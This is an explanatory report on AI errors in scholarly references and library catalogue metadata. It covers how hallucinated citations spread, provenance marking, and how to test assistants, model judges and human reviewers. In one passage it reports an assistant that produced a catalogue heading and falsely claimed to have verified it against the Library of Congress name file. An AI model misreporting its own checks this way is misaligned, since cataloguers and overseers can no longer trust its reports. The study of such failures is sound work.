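Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. Some real works can't be found because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise in missing titles since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that papers in the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The affected papers usually had only a few hallucinated references among many real ones.

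Editors and moderators removed few hallucinated references. An estimated 78.8% got past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, who do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

Some invented references then get database entries. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay explains how this happens in Google Scholar. The search engine extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to works it already lists. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone. This is useful for a real book that exists only in print, but it also gives an invented paper a search result and a citation count. One nonexistent paper had 43 citations. Library software can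 also turn such a reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with a button for requesting a copy.

Authors who trust these entries can spread the error without using AI themselves. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a cited paper that had a Google Scholar entry but had never appeared at the 2024 conference named in the reference. Not every such error starts with a language model. Some papers citing Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay warns that the dates may be unreliable.

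Copying also makes an invented reference harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. Their estimate would therefore leave out any invented reference that enough authors had copied.

A second audit produced a much lower count. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that a team at Columbia University checked 126 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The team found just over 4,000 fabricated ones, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The Columbia team counted individual references left after a series of filters, while Zhao and colleagues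 estimated a total from the rise in missing titles. The true number is uncertain, but both teams found the rate is rising. Topaz, who led the Columbia work, told Retraction Watch that this contamination does not go away as AI improves.

Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch because a search can show that the work does not exist. Valid but wrong values, such as the date in Halvorsen's record, may be copied without correction more often, but these audits did not measure that.

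### Errors in shared catalogues

An error in a WorldCat record can reach every library that copies the record. OCLC, which runs WorldCat, says on a support page that it will not prevent members from adding AI-generated metadata. Its *Special Cataloging Guidelines* allow even records that no cataloguer has checked against the item, as long as they carry a note and a code that marks them as preliminary. AI-made errors could therefore spread this way, but the guidelines don't give the number of such records or how many are wrong.

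Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*, guidance for the university's library staff, describes a system that adds a field to each AI-generated record to keep it out of WorldCat until a cataloguer has reviewed it. However, the record appears in Harvard's public catalogue unless staff suppress it, so readers can find and reuse an unreviewed draft.

Correcting one copy of a record doesn't always correct the others. Harvard sends most of its records to OCLC only once, so if a cataloguer later corrects a record in Harvard's catalogue, the WorldCat version may stay wrong. In the Orbis Cascade Alliance, a group of academic libraries in the north-western United States, a local correction can be lost because the group's shared system overwrites its records with the WorldCat versions. The Alliance's *Cataloging at the WorldCat Level* therefore requires members to make corrections in WorldCat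 itself. This takes more coordination, but one correction can then reach every member.

Duplicate records are another obstacle. *Uncovering hidden duplicates in WorldCat* (Ramsey, 2026) shows two records for the same novel, a sparse one from before publication and a fuller one from afterwards. If both contained the same wrong heading, correcting one would leave the other for libraries to copy. According to *Striking the right balance* (Bryant and Dortmund, 2025), OCLC has used a machine learning model to help remove more than 9 million duplicates.

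### Use in analyses and later models

A wrong value in a record can hide data that belong in a study or let in data that don't. In Sundaram and colleagues' test, faulty records hid most of the relevant cancer samples from searches by tissue. AI did not cause those faults, but an assistant's errors could hide data in the same way. An unsupported phrase can attract the wrong users, since search rankings sometimes favour less faithful descriptions.

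The harm to a study's conclusions depends on how much the missing data matter. An economist who combines 200 heating surveys might get nearly the same result without Duluth's, but one who has only three surveys from cold cities might not. *GhostCite* (2026) argues that invented references also distort statistics that depend on citation counts, such as a journal's impact factor. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

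Wrong values can also become reference labels, as some of ChEMBL's probably did in the bioassay test. People had assigned those labels, but AI-made errors in reference labels could be harder to notice because people shift their labels towards a model's suggestions. If a curator accepts an assistant's mistake and a developer later uses the record as a reference label, an assistant that repeats the mistake will be marked correct.

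An assistant can pick up errors without further training if it consults existing records. OCLC's cataloguing software now suggests class numbers and subject headings based on WorldCat data, which OCLC says saves time and improves accuracy (*WorldShare Record Manager release notes September 2025*, 2025). Drawing on hundreds of millions of library records is sensible, but if some contain a wrong heading, the software could suggest it for similar books. Cataloguers who accepted the suggestion would then add the error to more WorldCat records.

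Tay found an example of this loop on the web. When asked about the nonexistent paper with 43 citations, the free version of ChatGPT answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that merely cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake.

Researchers agree less about whether models will learn these errors in training. Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn today's hallucinated references, because developers often train on the open papers that contain them. Tay doubts that such errors are frequent enough to have much influence. The research on identifiers supports Tay where an error has only a few copies, since models hardly ever recall codes that rarely appear in print. Models would be more likely to learn an error that appears in hundreds of catalogues.

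### Why correcting the original is not enough

A hypothetical example shows how copying multiplies errors. An institution drafts 10,000 records with an assistant, and 5% of them, or 500, are seriously wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of these, which leaves 200. Other catalogues then make three copies of each record, which adds 600 wrong records. If the institution later corrects all 200 originals, the 600 copies are still wrong.

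| What the institution does | Wrong originals | Wrong copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after release | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Corrects every original | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Corrects every original and gets 80% of the copies corrected | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Catches 80% of the errors before release, then does nothing | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Better review before release leaves fewer errors than correcting every original afterwards, because catching an error early also prevents three wrong copies. Correcting both the originals and the copies would leave the fewest errors, but the institution would have to find all 200 originals and know who had copied them.

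Some records are copied more often than others. A record for an unpublished letter may have no copies, while one for a popular textbook may have hundreds. More people also use the textbook's record, so somebody is more likely to notice a mistake in it.

### Marking values and keeping versions

Finding the 200 wrong originals is difficult if nobody can tell how each value got into its record. Provenance is recorded information about who or what produced a value, when and from what evidence. For the date in Halvorsen's record, it might look like this:

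| Provenance item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 2021, in the time period field |
| Produced by | The assistant's model and version, using prompt 7 |
| Date | 4 March 2026 |
| Evidence | Methods note, page 1, the sentence about mailing the questionnaire |
| Review | A named curator accepted the value on 6 March 2026 |

If a user reports that the date is wrong, the curator can see that the assistant confused the mailing date with the period the data describe, and can then list every other time period that came from prompt 7. Suppose the assistant used this prompt to draft 1,000 of the 10,000 records, and those drafts contain 120 of the 200 remaining errors. About one in eight of those 1,000 records would be wrong. Without provenance, the curator would have to search all 9,700 unrepaired records, of which only about one in 49 is wrong.

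The software should record these details itself, because a model's account of its work may be false. Bryant and Dortmund describe an assistant that produced the heading "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994" with a statement that it had been verified against the Library of Congress name file. The authorised heading has no dates. Marking the heading as AI-generated could have prompted a cataloguer to check it.

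MARC has had a field for recording the provenance of metadata since 2012. The Library of Congress' *883* (2020) describes this field, which links to another field in the record and shows whether a machine produced all, part or none of that field's content. It can also hold the name of the process, a confidence value, the date, the responsible institution, the source record and an expiry date, which a library could use to schedule a new check. It has no subfield for the passage that supports a value, so an institution that wants to keep this evidence needs to store it elsewhere.

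Versioning means keeping each earlier state of a record, with the date and author of every change. It lets a curator restore a correct value that an assistant replaced, and identify which copies were made while the record was wrong. The World Bank recommends keeping versions of AI-generated metadata and rechecking it periodically. It also advises institutions to review such metadata before publication and to mark anything that AI has generated or changed.

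Library bodies agree that AI's role should be visible, but their rules are still developing. In *Intelligence, artificial and otherwise*, written for a working group on AI at RDA, an international cataloguing standard, Cohen and Chou (2026) say that catalogues must make AI's involvement transparent. The group is still working out how records should document it. The PCC, a cooperative cataloguing programme that includes the Library of Congress, asked a task group for best practices, and the group submitted its final report in October 2025. A presentation from the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI, 2025) recommends recording provenance, especially for unreviewed AI output, and updating it as needed.

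Some institutions already mark AI content publicly. The US National Archives' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) / Machine Generated Label* marks individual contributions such as tags, transcriptions and translations. American University Library (2025) instead lists 13 kinds of information in its digital collections that AI may have generated, including titles, dates and subjects. A general notice takes little work and warns readers to be careful, but they can't tell from it whether AI produced a particular date.

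### How the marks get lost

Cataloguers often remove the AI note after review. Under OCLC's guidelines, they should leave it out if they check a record against the item before adding it to WorldCat, and may delete an existing note if they check the record later. Harvard's draft also recommends removing the note before sharing a record. But reviewers miss errors, so a checked record may still need a warning. In the invented example, all 200 wrong records had passed review. If the reviewers had followed OCLC's guidelines, none of those records would carry the note, and the people who copied them could not tell that AI had written them.

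Bryant and Dortmund report that librarians are unsure when AI-generated metadata should become simply "cataloger-reviewed content". A permanent warning could make people distrust good records. After review, librarians could replace the warning with a note of which model produced the value and who approved it. The public catalogue could hide this note while the version history kept it.

Software can lose marks too. MARC/RDA Working Group's *Recording Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Formats* (2020) notes that many library systems are not set up for the subfield that connects field 883 to the value it describes. Without that link, a system may keep the mark but not show which value it belongs to. Marks for a whole record are also of limited use once several institutions have edited it. One record in the paper lists 29 changes by libraries and other organisations but does not show who changed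 what. When someone exports single values to a spreadsheet or another format, marks elsewhere in the record may not go with them.

A mark inside the field is more likely to stay with the value. In Alma, Ex Libris lets libraries automatically add a provenance subfield to chosen fields that the assistant generates, before the software merges them into an existing record. Slides from the University of Liège, *Cataloguing with AI in Alma* (2025), describe separate search indexes for records the assistant created and records it enriched. These features help a library find its own AI-assisted records, but another library's system might discard the subfield or lack the indexes.

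The evidence needed to check a record can also disappear. Harvard warns staff that Alma does not save the photographs and PDFs they give the assistant. A cataloguer who later doubts a publication year may see from the record that AI supplied it, but will need the book or new scans to check it.

### Correcting the copies

To correct copies, an institution could issue a recall notice giving each record's identifier, the affected field, the wrong value, the right value and the dates during which the error was public. For Halvorsen's survey, the notice would list 2021 as the wrong value and 2015-2019 as the right value for the time period field. A receiving program should make the change only if the field still contains 2021, so it doesn't overwrite a correction somebody has already made.

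The institution also needs to know which catalogues have copies of the faulty record. If it keeps a log of the catalogues that harvest its records, it can notify them directly. WorldCat shows which libraries hold a book, but not which of them copied the faulty record or have since corrected it. A recall based on WorldCat holdings would therefore reach some libraries that don't need it and miss others that do.

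People who downloaded the metadata for research are harder to reach, because the repository may not know who they are. The repository can publish a dated list of corrections and put a version number in every download. An economist who selected surveys last year could then check the list for corrections made since that version, find that the Duluth survey actually covers 2015 to 2019, and decide whether to repeat the analysis.

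## How should an assistant be tested before and during use?

Correcting errors after release is slow and rarely reaches every copy, so it pays to measure an assistant's errors before anyone publishes its drafts. Published accuracy figures can't replace an institution's own test, because results vary so much with the model, the field and the type of item. Halvorsen's repository could run a test like this:

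1. Choose about 300 records, with extra ones of the rare and difficult types.
2. Have two curators fill in each field from the files without seeing the assistant's output, then settle their disagreements. "Cannot be determined" is an allowed answer.
3. Decide how much harm each kind of error does and what result would be good enough.
4. Run the assistant several times and score each field separately.
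5. Repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or settings.
6. Once the assistant is in use, plant errors among its drafts to see whether reviewers still catch them.

### Choosing the records

The best test records are ones the assistant can't have seen in training, such as deposits awaiting publication. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, give similar advice for testing models that screen papers for literature reviews. The institution should also set aside records that nobody uses while writing the prompt. Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, adjusted their subject indexing system on 1,000 records and evaluated it on a different 1,000.

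The number of records tested limits what a good result can show. Suppose the assistant makes no errors in a field across *n* records. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Records checked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
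| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 30 records or more, dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same answer.

These limits assume that the records are independent. If 50 of the 300 came from one depositor who always uses the same template, the assistant might get all 50 right or all 50 wrong, so they would count for much less than 50 independent records. Madeyski and colleagues advise against this kind of formula for that reason and suggest drawing many smaller samples from the test set to see how much the scores vary. That doesn't help when the test set contains no errors, so the limits in the table are best read as optimistic.

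A random sample contains very few records of a rare type. Suppose a repository has 10,000 records, of which 100 describe audio recordings. A random 300 would include about three of them, and three correct records would leave the error rate for audio anywhere up to 63%. The repository could sample the rare types more heavily instead, as in this invented result:

| Type | Records in the repository | Records tested | Wrong | Error rate |
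|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Interview transcripts | 900 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Audio recordings | 100 | 60 | 18 | 30% |

Of the 300 tested records, 33 (11%) are wrong, but this is higher than the rate for the whole repository because audio recordings are heavily overrepresented in the sample. To estimate the repository's rate, the curator weights each type's error rate by its share of the collection: 0.90 × 5% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 5.7%. The repository might then use the assistant for surveys and keep writing the audio records by hand. The survey estimate is slightly less precise than it would be with a random sample of 300, which would include about 270 surveys.

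### What each measure shows and hides

No single score covers every kind of error, so the test needs several.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Format validity | Whether values exist in the vocabulary and follow the rules for the field | Valid but wrong values, such as 2021 for the period Halvorsen's survey covers |
| Exact match | How often the assistant gives the experts' answer | Useful answers in different words, and faults in the reference labels |
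| Precision and recall for each class | Failure on rare classes, which an overall average conceals | Chance, when a class has only a few records |
| Support in the source | Whether a passage backs the value | Passages that contain the value but mean something else |
| Correct abstention | How often the assistant leaves a field blank when the experts could not fill it | Blanks where the files did contain the answer |
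| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same value | Errors that the assistant makes every time |

Format validity is the easiest thing to measure, and the measurement should include failures on the first attempt. D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, who work at a German national library, told GPT-4o to choose subject terms from the official vocabulary and return them in a fixed format. For some records it broke the format or returned malformed codes, and they had to run it again. A score based only on the final output would leave out these failures.

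Tests of abstention should measure both how often the assistant leaves a field blank when the answer can't be determined and how often it does so when it can. Suppose experts mark 60 of 300 licence fields as impossible to determine. If the assistant leaves 45 of those 60 blank, and 24 of the other 240, the rates are 75% and 10%. An institution that measured only the first rate could raise it to 100% by making the assistant leave every field blank.

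### Automatic scores and librarians' judgements

Exact match is the usual automatic score for subject terms, and a contest called LLMs4Subjects shows how far it can differ from a librarian's opinion. *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Teams received titles and abstracts from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Their systems had to suggest a ranked list of up to 50 terms from the GND, a vocabulary that German-speaking libraries share.

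The organisers first compared the suggestions with the terms already in the library's catalogue. Then TIB's subject librarians spent three weeks judging the top 20 suggestions for 122 records from 14 subject areas. They marked each term as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or wrong. The table shows the four teams that led the automatic ranking. Both rankings use average recall, and the precision figures are for each system's first five suggestions.

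| Team | Automatic rank | Librarians' rank | Precision against the catalogue | Precision, librarians | Precision, librarians, counting irrelevant terms as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | 1 | 4 | 26% | 46% | 66% |
| DUTIR831 | 2 | 2 | 26% | 49% | 70% |
| RUC Team | 3 | 3 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| DNB-AI | 4 | 1 | 25% | 53% | 74% |

The librarians accepted roughly twice as many terms as the automatic comparison did, partly because the catalogue lists only a few terms per record. If a record has three, a system that offers five suggestions can't score above 60%, however good the other two are.

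Recall, unlike precision, was lower after the librarians' review. DNB-AI's first five suggestions included 47% of the catalogue's terms, but only 34% of the terms counted as correct after the review, because the librarians had added correct terms that the catalogue lacked. Exact matching against a catalogue can therefore understate an assistant's precision and overstate its recall. The size of the gap is uncertain because the automatic scores cover many more records than the 122 that the librarians saw.

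DNB-AI's rise from fourth to first has at least two explanations. Kluge and Kähler, who built it, point out that they did not train it on the library's records, so it could suggest helpful terms that broke the library's formal indexing rules. In their own tests, it missed the catalogue's term "law" but suggested "international law" and "European law", which score zero under exact match. The other explanation is that the automatic ranking averaged recall over lists of up to 50 terms, while DNB-AI's lists had only 18 on average. On a combined score for the first five suggestions, it came third.

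The librarians' scores aren't a perfect standard either, because they judged terms they had already been shown. Schroeder and colleagues found that people are much more likely to choose a label after seeing it suggested. The librarians' scores are therefore probably too high, while scores based on exact matches are probably too low. An institution could get a more accurate score by mixing the assistant's terms with those the experts chose independently and asking another cataloguer to judge the whole list without knowing which are which.

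In a larger study at the German National Library, Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first. Their paper, *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, compared indexing methods on 4,651 books, spread equally over 20 subject groups so that small fields counted as much as large ones. The table gives the results for two methods that read the first 30,000 characters of each book. The scores combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

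| Measure | Program trained on the library's past records | Group of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Match with existing terms | 0.398 | 0.364 |
| The same, with extra weight for rare terms | 0.339 | 0.362 |
| Experts' ratings of usefulness | 0.512 | 0.601 |

For the last row, subject experts rated five suggestions per book from "false" to "very useful", judging whether each term would help someone find that book. A library that looked only at the first row would have chosen the trained program. The group of language models is the same system that did well in the contest, so the two results are not independent. When both methods worked from titles alone, the group took about a second per book, roughly 100 times as long as the trained program. Kähler and colleagues consider it too slow for large daily volumes.

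### Weighting errors by harm

All these scores weight errors equally, which can lead researchers to choose a nearly useless model for literature screening. Wrongly rejecting a relevant paper may cause the review to lose that evidence permanently, while wrongly keeping an irrelevant one wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test in which now-superseded models screened 9,695 papers for a software engineering review. Only 515 were relevant. The scores in the last column are calculated from their counts, with 10 points deducted for each relevant paper missed and 1 point for each irrelevant paper kept.

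| Model or rule | Accuracy | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 326 | 213 | 3,473 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 226 | 331 | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 30 | 1,743 | 2,043 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 10 | 7,598 | 7,698 |
| Reject every paper | 94.7% | 515 | 0 | 5,150 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model but missed 63% of the relevant papers, and rejecting every paper would have been more accurate still. GPT-4o had the lowest cost. GPT-4.1 nano missed fewer relevant papers, but it kept so many irrelevant ones that it saved little work.

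The ranking depends on the weight. GPT-4.1 mini would rank above GPT-4o at 5 to 1, but below it once the weight passes about 7 to 1. Madeyski and colleagues admit that they have no independent justification for 10 to 1. They recommend asking the people who would bear the consequences what weight to use, or trying several weights to see whether the ranking changes. They also recommend publishing the full counts of right and wrong decisions so that others can apply their own weights. Only 7 of the 29 evaluations they reviewed had published these counts.

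They consider their advice untested for data extraction, the task closest to drafting metadata, but the principle is easy to apply there. Suppose a repository counts a wrong licence as 20 points of harm and a vague subject term as 1. If assistant A produces 30 vague terms and one wrong licence in a test, and B produces 12 vague terms and four wrong licences, B makes about half as many errors (16 against 31) but does more harm (92 points against 50).

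The institution should set its error limits before it sees the results, while it does not yet favour a particular assistant. It should also check that the test is large enough to show whether an assistant meets them. Confirming that no more than 1% of licences are wrong, for example, takes about 300 records with no errors.

### Repeating the test

An assistant that gives the right answer once may not give it again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 136 groups of four similar questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly, four times each, averaged 85.8%.

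This drop would be much larger if errors were random. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is right 97.8% of the time, so with random errors it would have only a 70% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row (0.978^16), yet it achieved 92.4%. The errors are concentrated on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and repeated runs can't expose those errors because the answers agree.

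Testing small changes to the input reveals more failures. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A library could test the same photograph with and without a scan date in its file name, since ChatGPT sometimes copied such dates into the 4-H records. If cataloguers will upload photographs, the library should also test with real photographs rather than typed text, because misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test.

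*The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, recommends running each input three times, which costs almost nothing. However, three runs can miss occasional inconsistency. An assistant that departs from its usual answer one time in five would still give that answer all three times in about half of such checks (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

An assistant should be retested after any change, even one that seems minor. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 35% to 68% when Kelly and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Providers can also change the model without the user's involvement. During the same project, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to a newer model. An institution should record which model actually answered and rerun the test when that changes.

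Testing with the same records each time makes small changes easier to interpret. Suppose an update raises the number of correct time periods from 270 to 276 out of 300 by fixing 18 errors and introducing 12 new ones. If the update made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 36% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. The 12 new errors are worth examining before anyone installs the update.

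### Using a language model as the judge

Experts have little time to score thousands of values after every update, so many developers have another language model do it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three low-priced language models make about 5,000 judgements each, for roughly $2 to $20 per model. A person taking two minutes per judgement would need about 167 hours to make as many as one model did.

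The risk depends on what the judge receives. If it has the expert's answer, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, then had another company's model re-examine the answers marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of them as possibly acceptable. The researchers did not run this check on the answers marked right, where a repository would find any wrong values the judge had accepted.

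A judge without the expert's answer must decide for itself whether 2021 is the right time period, and it may be misled by the same sentence that misled the assistant. Rao and Callison-Burch found a strong tendency to share errors when they compared language models with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. When one decision model was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, and for the other decision model they did so 86.5% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time, though some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the human labels.

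Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × *r*)

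Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.128), and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

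Judges can also favour particular assistants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company, and underrates stronger ones. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, language models too often judged documents relevant. Their judgments were inadequate for comparing search systems by precision or recall in the first ten results, but usable with measures that give more weight to the top of the list.

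An institution can still use a judge if it measures the judge's errors on records that experts have labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building those error rates into the final estimate. In a simple version, a judge might approve 98% of right values, 60% of wrong ones, and 95% of everything the assistant produces. If *x* is the true share of right values, then 0.98*x* + 0.60(1 − *x*) = 0.95, so *x* is about 92%. The assistant's error rate is therefore nearly 8%, although the judge rejected only 5% of the values. The correction is reliable only if the labelled sample contains enough wrong values. A sample of 300 with an 8% error rate has only 24, so the 60% would be a rough figure.

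### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Once an assistant is in use, the people who review its drafts need testing too. If reviewers make few corrections in a month, the drafts may be good or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Planting errors can show which is true. A program changes a few correct values, such as replacing a survey's time period with the year the questionnaire went out, and counts how many of the changes reviewers catch.

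Similarly, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies whose staff oversee AI agents measure the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and people miss. According to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of those human reviewers.

Planted errors should include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in research papers. Some of the subtlest came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. A test on catalogue records could similarly remove a necessary subject term. The peer review test did not count false alarms, but a repository can do so by tracking how often reviewers reject correct values that nobody has altered.

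A log of which sources reviewers opened can help explain a low catch rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it looked up all nine lines. The test did not involve people, but similarly, a curator who approves a wrong date without opening the methods note needs more time or a better link to the source, while one who approves it after opening the note probably needs training.

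A catch rate based on only a few planted errors is imprecise. If reviewers catch 28 of 40, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. A fall to 60% the next month might be due to chance, so the trend over several months is a better guide.

Reviewers may also do worse on real errors than on planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a system that answers questions from databases. Checks that relied on a language model stopped 70% to 90% of the planted errors of each kind, but the overall system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced.

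The difference in how easily reviewers catch planted and real errors affects an institution's estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and also find 140 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to catch, there were 200 in total and 60 are still in the catalogue. If reviewers catch only 44% of real errors, there were about 320 and about 180 remain.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. Copying them from mistakes the assistant made in earlier tests, or that users reported, keeps them realistic. The program needs to record every value it changes and restore the correct ones before release, so that the test doesn't add errors to the catalogue.
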